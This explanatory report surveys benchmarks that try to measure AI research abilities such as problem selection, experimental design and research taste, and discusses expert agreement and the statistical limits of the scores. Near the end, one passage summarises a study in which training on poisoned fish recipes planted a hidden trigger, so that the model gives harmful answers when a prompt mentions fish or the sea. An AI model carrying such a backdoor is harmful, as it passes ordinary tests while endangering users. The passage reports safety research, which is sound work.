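# Research abilities that machine-learning research benchmarks leave unmeasured

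## What ML research benchmarks score and which abilities they leave out

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. It produced the large language models behind today's chatbots, and ML researchers look for better ways to build and train such systems. AI companies now use their own models for part of this work, and several groups have tried to measure how much of it the models can do. They rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results, so that anyone can compare one model with another or with people. Benchmarks of research tasks usually test an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running it and reading the output. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold.

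An AI system that could do AI research would help build its successors, so forecasters watch benchmark scores closely. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that forecasters extrapolate from what is easy to measure rather than from how close AI is to doing AI research. The work that is easy to measure is mostly engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts generating and selecting ideas among the relevant skills, but notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering tasks.

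### From a question to a written result

Suppose a researcher at a company that trains language models suspects that its model is bad at Basque and Zulu because nobody chose the training text carefully. She has to decide that this problem deserves a month of her time more than a dozen others do. Then she has to guess what would help, gather data, find a way to measure improvement, run experiments, interpret the results, and write a document that persuades her colleagues to change how they train the model.

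Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark from the group P-Zero Research, give an example task on much the same subject. The agent must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model to train on them is small, and its architecture and training script do not change. Set beside the researcher's project, the task looks like this:

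| Step in the project | What the task supplies | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The question | Nothing |
| Forming hypotheses | Nothing | Guesses about which documents help, or whether repeating scarce Zulu text pays |
| Finding data | The pool, and clean text for checking | Selection from the pool |
| Deciding what counts as success | The metric | Nothing |
| Running experiments | One chip and a training script | What to try, and in what order |
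| Reading the results | A score for each language | Whether a difference is real, and what follows from it |
| Deciding when to stop | A computing budget | How to spend it |
| Writing up and persuading | No such step | Nothing |

The metric in the row on success averages the model's error over the nine languages and counts each equally, although the pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. An improvement in Zulu is therefore worth as much as the same improvement in Mandarin. That weighting is a choice, and a researcher at a company would have to argue for it, perhaps against people with good reasons to disagree, whereas the agent receives it as part of the task.

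### How an automatically scored task works

The agent receives written instructions that state the goal, the rules, and the available files and tools. It works within a budget, which in the language task is 40 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, here an Nvidia H100). The agent can check its score on the validation set as often as it likes and use it to improve. The final score comes from a test set that the agent never sees, because anyone who tunes long enough against a visible score begins to fit chance features of the data behind it.

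A program then computes the result, which by itself means little. The designers therefore usually have people attempt the same task under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn put each result $y$ on a scale between a deliberately weak solution and the best expert attempt:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

If the weak solution had an error of 4.0, the expert's 3.6 and the agent's 3.7 (made-up numbers), the agent would score 0.75, because it achieved three quarters of the expert's improvement. This is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can score the result against a criterion fixed in advance. Such tasks suit hill-climbing, which means making a small change, checking the score, keeping the change if the score improved, and repeating.

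Two benchmarks from 2024, *RE-Bench* and MLE-bench, became models for later ones. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven research-engineering problems, such as making a GPU program run faster, and includes results from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, and half as high when both had 32 hours in total. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle and uses the human leaderboards for comparison.

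A recent example is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents ten hours on one H100 to tune a small base language model for a target benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own tuned versions averaged 51.1%. By November 2026 the gap was much smaller. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the official version on one of the four original base models.

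PostTrainBench gives agents unusual freedom. They get no starter code or training data, and they may search the web. But the task still specifies the base model, the target, the means of evaluation and the budget, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version reached 67%. Google was tuning its version for general use, whereas the agent only had to improve the score on that test and did not have to decide what the model should be good at.

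Automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges these advantages, though it criticizes relying on such scoring. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic format as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours, and adds that departing from it takes more time and money. The same format underlies the best-known trend in the field, the "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR, which measures a model's ability by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. The current version uses 228 tasks, each consisting of instructions and an automated scoring function, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

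Benchmark scores need careful interpretation even for the abilities they cover. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature and concludes that a comparison can't be interpreted without knowing the budgets and how the evaluators selected among attempts. In RE-Bench, for example, the winner changed with the number of hours. Human baselines also depend on how well the people tested know the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Benchmark tasks need little background knowledge by design, so they compare a model with a capable newcomer, whereas much research is done by people who already know the project and why earlier attempts failed.

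### The abilities left out

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot use hill-climbing to come up with a set of candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that an approach has failed and it should start over. These tasks are part of open-ended research, in which the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. At least six abilities are involved, and they are hard to score for different reasons.

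Problem selection means deciding which questions are worth working on. It may take years to see whether a choice was good, because that depends on whether other people build on the answer, but *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes current evaluations as "predominantly short-horizon and immediate". The survey recommends following AI-written papers over time to see who adopts and reuses them. Asking experts for their judgment is quicker, but they sometimes disagree. For TASTE, a 2026 benchmark of AI safety proposals, Anthropic had researchers score proposals and compared their preferences within pairs. Agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had enough ratings to measure it.

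Hypothesis generation means proposing explanations or methods that might be right and would be worth knowing about if they were. It is hard to score because nobody has a good measure of novelty. A proposal can look unlike earlier work and still be derivative, and *AutoResearch AI* describes the usual substitutes (textual distance from earlier papers, ratings by a language model or an expert) as weak proxies. Scoring hypotheses by whether they turn out to be true doesn't work either, because many excellent ones are false.

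Designing an experiment means choosing the run that would best distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals at a tolerable cost, with the right comparisons and controls. This is the easiest of the six abilities to measure. TasteVal does so by keeping the problem fixed, letting a model choose the experiments, and seeing how far it gets. But an expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, so a benchmark built this way has few tasks and few people to compare with. A well-made experiment that only rules out an idea also adds little to a final score.

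*rTaste* (2026), a benchmark of early research judgment, provides labels for interpreting ambiguous results. A run can count for a hypothesis, against it, or be mixed, meaning that it shows two clear effects that point opposite ways. It can also be inconclusive, or the available numbers may not allow a judgment at all. Suppose the researcher repeats her Zulu documents several times. If Zulu clearly improves and Turkish clearly gets worse, the result is mixed. If Zulu improves by less than the usual difference between two identical runs, and an effect large enough to matter remains possible, the result is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive, and not evidence against her idea, if a bug kept the repeated documents out of the training data. These rules are enough for clear cases, but they don't determine how large an effect has to be to matter, or whether the measurement bears on the question.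 *pAI/MSc* (2026), which presents an AI system for ML theory research, lists the second judgment among the parts of research that remain "stubbornly human".

Managing a project over weeks involves dividing up time and money, keeping track of what has been tried, and dropping a direction before it uses up the budget. A single trial of this ability can take as long as the project itself. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use, needed experts to spend days grading, and could study only two papers. Kwa and colleagues note that long tasks need equally long human attempts as a baseline, and that success on realistic, difficult tasks is often too complex to score automatically.

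The last ability is coordinating with people and other agents. It includes splitting up work, asking for help, taking criticism and telling colleagues what they need to know. Kwa and colleagues expect that coordinating or competing with others makes work harder, but none of the tasks they used involved another agent. Because success belongs to the whole group, it is hard to credit to one member. An evaluator would have to rerun the project with that member replaced and everyone else behaving as before, but the others would behave differently with a new member.

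### Research taste, and the case for measuring it separately

Researchers often group several of these abilities under the term research taste. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both study the inner workings of neural networks, use it to mean the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. One can divide it into strategic taste, used to choose a problem, and tactical taste, used to choose how to approach it. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. They call the last two experimental taste, and measure only those. Managing a long project and working with others fit awkwardly under any of these definitions, so a model with excellent taste could still be a poor researcher.

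Under all of these definitions, taste is a matter of degree. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses the word descriptively, for the choices a research community actually makes about which earlier work to build on and which problems to pursue. A model scores well by predicting those choices. According to its appendix, a close match does not imply better research, and a proposal that matches nothing might be a valuable direction that everyone missed.

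Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*, argues for testing judgment apart from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments. On PostTrainBench, which combines the two in one score, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, though its knowledge of how to train models was presumably the same both times. A low score may therefore come from bad ideas or poor tools, and a high one may come from competent execution of ideas that anyone in the field would have had.

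Research taste is difficult to measure separately from implementation. Jaffe and Sherburn observe that benchmarks which run a whole project mix the two, while most dedicated tests of judgment look backwards, for instance by having models rank papers that people have already finished. They instead have the tested model propose experiments and a second, fixed model carry them out. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) takes a simpler approach, keeping a single agent and using the record of intermediate results to score three parts of its work: which directions it pursued, whether it turned them into valid runs, and how it used the feedback. This helps to locate a failure, but it only works on verifiable tasks, where a program can score every step.

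### METR's messiness rubric

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much benchmark tasks differ from real research. They listed 16 properties that real work often has and benchmark tasks often lack, then had two contractors and a researcher mark which properties each task had. A task's messiness score, from 0 to 16, is the number of properties marked.

| Source of messiness | Factors |
|---|---|
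| Origin and novelty | The task comes from real life, without simplification; it has an unusual constraint that makes it hard; the solver must seek out information it could not know beforehand |
| Costly mistakes | A key resource is limited; the starting state is hard to restore; an early irreversible mistake is fairly likely; an opponent exploits weak play |
| Confusing surroundings | The environment changes by itself; causes are hard to tell apart; the work needs real-time coordination |
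| Unclear success | Scoring is not fully automatic; the scoring rule is partly hidden; the solver has no ready way to check its answer; the result must also be useful in ways the instructions do not spell out |
| Changes to the solver | It must modify itself or make its own tools or data; it must make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

The tasks in METR's original time-horizon study, including RE-Bench, had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. But agents were improving just as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

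That second finding matters more for forecasting, and it is encouraging for anyone who expects the gap to close. But it comes from tasks that scored between 0 and 8 out of 16, and the trend may not hold at 12. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the rubric is biased, because they picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the day. Not every kind of messiness makes a task harder for a model. When the researchers scrambled the file names in one search task, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the rewritten prompt no longer contained a misleading search term. For research, the larger gap is that none of the 16 factors concerns choosing the problem, so even a task that scores 16 could come with its question already chosen.

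### Unmeasured, absent and limiting

The absence of a benchmark for an ability does not show that models lack that ability. Even if models do lack it, showing that this will hold AI research back requires further evidence.

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared eleven earlier benchmarks of AI research and found that none assessed qualities such as integrity, careful checking or awareness of uncertainty. This gap in testing doesn't show whether models have these qualities. Wang and colleagues then wrote 82 tasks meant to be easy for a human researcher but easy for an agent to get wrong. The best system passed 68.3%, which indicates partial ability. Experimental taste was also largely unmeasured until TasteVal, where the best model did better than the experts.

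Showing that models lack an ability requires testing for it and seeing them fail, ideally with more than one model and more than one scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues have evidence of this sort. Their agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two original studies rejected both of the resulting papers. Such a finding applies only to the models tested, and the next generation may do better.

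Whether a missing ability limits progress depends on the rest of the research process. If people choose a research question in an afternoon and the experiments take three months, it hardly matters that the model could not have chosen the question. If agents cut the experiments to a day, that afternoon becomes a significant part of the total time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup from making one part of a process faster. Even if a model matched the best human judgment, the bottleneck might be something else, such as the supply of chips to run experiments on.

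Observers draw opposite conclusions from AI's growing part in the research pipeline. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes some who take it as evidence that full automation is on the way. They see judgment as one more skill that models will learn, as they learned programming. *pAI/MSc* represents the more cautious position, with a system that proposes, runs and drafts while a person stays responsible for the claims. The measurements that could decide between these views are not keeping up. METR titled its November 2026 update on the subject *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It is still unclear whether choosing problems, forming hypotheses, judging evidence and running long projects with other people will become the bottleneck once AI does the engineering,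 or whether AI will take over that work soon afterwards.

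## Do models choose the research proposals that experts prefer?

Evaluators can test problem selection without anyone carrying out the projects by showing a model pairs of proposals that experienced researchers have already compared. The model picks the better proposal in each pair and scores a point if the experts picked the same one, so guessing gives 50%. This test is less informative when experts often disagree. If two experts agree on only 55% of pairs, a model with excellent judgment might also match either of them about 55% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

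### Getting experts to agree

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton apply this design to AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They score models by agreement with experts because much of the field's work concerns how future systems will behave, so there are few results to check proposals against. They add that a model that can predict expert judgments could replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other.

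To generate proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have led to each. One such question is what research would help when defenses score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after release. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals per question, and AI graders and a supervised agent cut these to three, leaving 135 short proposals for 45 questions.

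Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four people assigned to each question. The four scored the question's three proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between people in different pairs, because partners might have talked each other into the same mistake.

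| Confidence of the person whose preference is checked | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The initial agreement of 53% is barely better than chance, and discussion did not raise it overall. Agreement rose only where people were strongly confident after the discussion. It reached 68% in those comparisons, which made up fewer than a fifth of the total. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors.

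Baig and colleagues also used a model to classify 129 disagreements among the researchers, taken from the transcripts. In 32%, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or missed earlier work, and more care could resolve these. Another 44% were differences of opinion about how well a technique would work, or about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. More reading time won't necessarily resolve those, and they limit how precisely agreement can measure taste.

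To get clearer cases, the benchmark uses only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, with a gap of at least two points between the proposals. Among pairs of proposals on the same question, this filter raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore also paired proposals from different questions and limited how often each proposal could appear, which produced 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

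Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate of human performance compares one score for each proposal, taken from people who had not talked to the original judge. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. This is the human baseline for models, and it applies to pairs where an expert saw a large difference and felt sure of it.

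### How far the scores differ from chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favorite in 60% of pairs, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 41%. The average was about 52%. For a model that guesses, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation from 50%, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

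or about 5 percentage points. Fable 5 is therefore roughly 1.9 standard errors above chance, right at the edge of what statisticians usually accept as a real effect. It is also the best of 19. If 19 models all flipped coins independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about one half. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the same proposals recur in many pairs.

Other results make luck a less likely explanation for Fable 5's result. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, more than three standard errors above chance, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

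Baig and colleagues attribute part of that contrast to the models following instructions too closely. They told both the researchers and the models to judge the idea itself and ignore how well a proposal answered its question. But on pairs that shared a question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on fit to the question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 points. This looks more like a failure to follow the guidance than a lack of taste, and it is probably fixable. But hiding the questions also lowered Fable 5's score on the other 74 pairs from 69% to 61%, so the 69% figure comes from the most favorable of several ways to analyze the data.

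The gap to human performance is uncertain too. The 77% could have been anything from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the cap happened to remove. Four proposals appear ten times each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, on which the human estimate is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. A difference of 8 points on so few pairs could easily be chance. A larger test could plausibly show Fable 5 either matching the experts or doing worse, whereas most of the other models clearly did worse.

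### Newer models and scores below 50%

To keep scoring far below 50%, a model has to prefer, with some consistency, the proposals that the experts liked less. Some models already did this in the original data. Without the four recurring proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 41% to 27%, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had done surprisingly well, fell from 56% to 40%. A model that happens to be right about one recurring proposal can get up to ten pairs right.

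In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that with a shortcut removed from the benchmark, scores decline from older models to newer ones, eventually falling below chance, and that the decline is largest for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may simply have a different research philosophy from the people who supplied the answers.

Baig and colleagues have some evidence for that reading. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The experts tended to prefer the proposals that the models called novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own preferences followed importance and had almost no connection with novelty. So the models could recognize a quality that the experts rewarded, but gave it little weight. Agreement scores can't show whether the models should have given it more.

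### Objections to scoring by agreement

The experts spent 90 minutes reading and scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A researcher deciding how to spend four months would read the earlier papers and perhaps try something out first. The models were also constrained, since they could not search the literature and most wrote between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens per answer. The experts and models might both do better with more time, and the gap between them could shrink or grow.

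People also had a discussion partner, while each model worked alone. Human agreement was close to chance before the discussions, so it is fair to conclude only that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals. A model can generate arguments for both sides as it reasons, but most of the models tested did no better with more reasoning.

All 92 answers came from six of the ten researchers, and one of them supplied 38. The main test asked models to predict the preferences of a particular researcher, identified only by a code. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own preference instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. With only 92 pairs, differences of that size between models or prompts mean little.

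The most serious objection is that nobody carried out the 50 projects, so the experts' favorites might have failed. Tests that use later citations or experimental results as the answer avoid this problem, though they have other weaknesses. Baig and colleagues accept that they measure a proxy. Because nothing firmer was available, they looked for cases where experts agree.

Side experiments by Baig and colleagues show that a quick expert judgment can reveal little. In one, researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The two kinds may have been equally good, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they may just as well have been choosing at random. In another, the team slipped two AI-written proposals into a real selection round for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th of 74, and none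 of the selectors noticed that a model had written them.

### Telling sound proposals from flawed ones

Experts may find it easier to agree on whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than on whether the hypothesis is worth testing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the first, narrower judgment, which is part of experimental taste. Here, a proposal is sound if its experiments could support the intended conclusion, and unsound if, for example, it compares a new method with the wrong alternatives or lets test data leak into training.

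The proposals were drawn from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading ML conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall merit. Papers were kept if confident reviewers largely agreed on them and dropped if their scores were middling. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each remaining paper, leaving out the results. This produced 641 proposals with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

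Twelve models judged all 1,099 proposals, first with a standard prompt and then with a severe one that told them to assume low soundness unless the plan was clearly strong. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first two and the number of proposals of each kind.

| Average over 12 models | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved (false positives) | 74.0% | 19.9% |
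| Sound proposals approved (recall) | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Share of all proposals approved | 84% | 29% |
| Share of approved proposals that were sound | 63% | 72% |
| Accuracy, with both kinds counted equally | 59% | 58% |

With the standard prompt, the models were too optimistic, approving 84% of the proposals when only 58% were sound. Of the proposals they approved, 63% were sound, only slightly more than the 58% expected from picking at random. The severe prompt raised the threshold for approval and made the models too pessimistic, but it hardly changed their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

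A judge is calibrated if its confidence, or here its rate of approval, matches how often it is right. A prompt between the standard and severe ones could correct a steady bias, but the right prompt differs from model to model. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the standard prompt, where it rejected 65% of the unsound proposals and approved 75% of the sound ones, but it rejected every proposal under the severe prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the severe prompt, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and still approving 66% of the sound ones. A laboratory that used a model to filter ideas would have to retest its prompt with each new model.

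The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked down a plan because its results were disappointing. Ho and colleagues had 12 ML researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so there is no estimate of how often a second expert would have agreed, and no human score to compare with the models'.

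The models do detect glaring errors. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. The flaws they missed were subtler. At its most balanced setting, an agent that searched the literature before judging did somewhat better overall than models with either prompt, but it still approved about 66% of the unsound proposals.

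All twelve models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but a newer model has shown signs of similar optimism. Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a biology exercise in which the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". An agent with this fault would tend to use its computing budget on small changes to known methods and rate them as discoveries.

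### Better designs, but not better questions

TASTE and SoundnessBench test how models judge proposals. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) instead has experts judge proposals that models write. Its political science benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former advisor.

In one experiment, 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model had 15 attempts and saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were PhD candidates in the field, chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well, and others were AI models. Both groups judged which design would answer its own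 question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak evidence of cause because the two groups differ in many other ways. Almost all the models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. Their designs instead used natural experiments, in which circumstances expose some people or places to a change more or less by chance. Both human and AI graders preferred these designs.

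The newest models mostly lost on the value of the question. They may lack a sense of what matters in political science, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers doubt that a model could outperform people where people share no standard. They also suggest that scholars may value a question partly because a person came up with it. The graders did not know who had written what, so this could not have influenced them directly, but it might help explain why the field has no standard that a model could learn.

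The models' success on design also calls for some caution, because nobody had carried out their proposals, whereas Snyder's designs had worked with existing data. A natural experiment can look convincing on paper but fail when a researcher finds that the records are missing or that the change was not random. The models had also seen 22 examples of the style they were competing against.

The split between design and questions will probably carry over to ML better than the particular scores will. ML researchers can usually run a controlled experiment instead of looking for a natural one, so a model's skill at finding natural experiments is of limited use to them. They can also check a design by running it, often within days, which gives developers something to train on. Neither field has a similarly quick way to check a choice of question. The safety researchers in TASTE disagreed about the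 merits of proposals nearly as often as they agreed, much as the political scientists did about questions. If models improve faster at design than at problem selection, part of the reason may be that experts can't give consistent feedback on which problem would have been a better choice.

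## Can models predict, or be trained to predict, which research succeeds?

When experts disagree about which proposal is better, an evaluator can look at what happened afterwards. The record includes citations, public leaderboard scores, what authors said they would study next, and which ideas the field pursued. The evaluator shows a model the idea, hides the outcome, and checks the model's prediction against the record. This doesn't require a panel of experts, so a test can use thousands of comparisons, whereas TASTE had 92. The same records can serve as training data. But they measure only particular kinds of success, and a model might learn to predict those without acquiring the judgment needed to choose research problems.

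### Citations as the answer

TastyBench, a benchmark from December 2025, measures a paper's success by its citation velocity, the rate at which it gains citations. The benchmark started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models, and kept the 38 that proposed better training algorithms for math, coding or reasoning. Each paper's velocity is the slope of a straight line fitted to its citations over its first 15 months. A model compares short descriptions of the papers' ideas two at a time, and the Elo system used in chess turns its choices into a ranking. The model's score is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by velocity.

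Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section. A correlation runs from −1 (the reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). At 0.525, the model would put roughly two pairs in three in the right order, compared with one in two by guessing.

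Introductions often hint at how well a method worked, so the developers treat a correlation of 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste when a model sees only the idea. They tested no people, so nobody knows how an expert would do. With at most 38 papers, the true correlation could also easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

### What the authors would do next

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on how visible the authors are. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) instead use the next steps that each paper's own authors recommended. They gave eight models the goal, hypotheses and main results of each of 19 ML papers from December 2025 to February 2026. In each of 80 pairs, the models chose between a next step that the paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair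 in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. For the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order. Ten people answered some of the same questions and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order. Counting each pair where a model's choice changed as half an agreement makes the figures comparable, because the model chose the authors' direction in one of the two orders. The best model then agrees with the authors about 75% of the time and the weakest between 54% and 59%. The people answered only 23 of the 80 questions, so it is unclear whether the best model really did better than they did.

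Always choosing the direction closer to the project description in wording and content would have matched the original researchers' choice in 80% of pairs, more often than any model did. A model could therefore score well just by matching text. A low score could also reflect a defensible difference of opinion, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' choice as correct. They found that the models' disagreements with the researchers mostly persisted when the prompt changed, even when it asked which direction the researchers would choose. In the most common disagreement, a model preferred a new method where the researchers had recommended better data or infrastructure.

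In July 2026, researchers tried a harder version of this test. They cut four AI safety papers down to their main finding and asked seven models to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal essentially matched an experiment in the original paper. This tests experimental taste more than problem selection, because the model is given the problem and the first result.

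Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper, but only two of seven from another. The second paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaves well in ordinary tests but gives harmful answers when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The five experiments that no model proposed all concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behavior with an instruction asking for it, so that the behavior is less likely to appear without the instruction. The authors had seen that their finding might undermine this technique.

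The models had other sensible ideas, such as checking whether a tester could discover the fish trigger without seeing the training data. A paper records one good plan out of many, so a model that leaves out one of the paper's experiments hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the newer, more capable Claude Fable 5 on all four papers, though results varied a lot from run to run.

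### Comparing proposals with a field's next papers

One way to account for there being many good plans is to compare a large set of proposals with everything a field later publishes. *IdeaTaste* does this for four areas: ML systems (making models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The models could search literature from before 2026, and their proposals were compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

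Six models wrote proposals as agents, with 20 steps each for searching, drafting and revising. All the agents knew the research area, and some also received an assigned topic, a map of the area's common topics, or an assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals. Each combination of model, area and setup produced 300 proposals, and further experiments brought the total to more than 90,000.

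To compare ideas, a language model summarizes every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, software finds the five most similar proposals, and a second model decides under each heading whether any of them is substantially the same. A shared topic or family of techniques is not enough. The idea-matching score is

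$$M = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $H$ is the set of human papers and $m_i(h)$ is 1 if a proposal matches paper $h$ under heading $i$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ depends on $p_i$, the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In ML systems, 28% of papers share a problem with a similar paper but only 4% share an approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much.

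Human papers score only 10.5% to 13.9% when compared with one another in this way. The models averaged 18% of that human level on ideas and 26% on a related measure of which earlier papers they cited. The researchers increased the number of proposals from two of the models to match the number of human papers, but the scores leveled off well below the human level.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had to work from the literature of 2025. Someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, and might be responding to the same new system as everyone else. This is probably part of why human papers resemble each other, and IdeaTaste acknowledges it by treating the human level as a reference line rather than a fair contest.

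IdeaTaste concludes that models identify the directions a research community pursues much more easily than the concrete approaches it takes. For example, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each word. A small device keeps most experts in slow storage, so fetching them takes time. A 2026 paper trained the model to keep using the experts it had recently loaded. One AI proposal addressed the same problem without changing the model, by predicting which experts a prompt would need. Another proposed the same approach as the paper.

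The table shows how often this happened under each heading. It averages the four areas, for agents with an assigned topic.

| Share of human papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7.1% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

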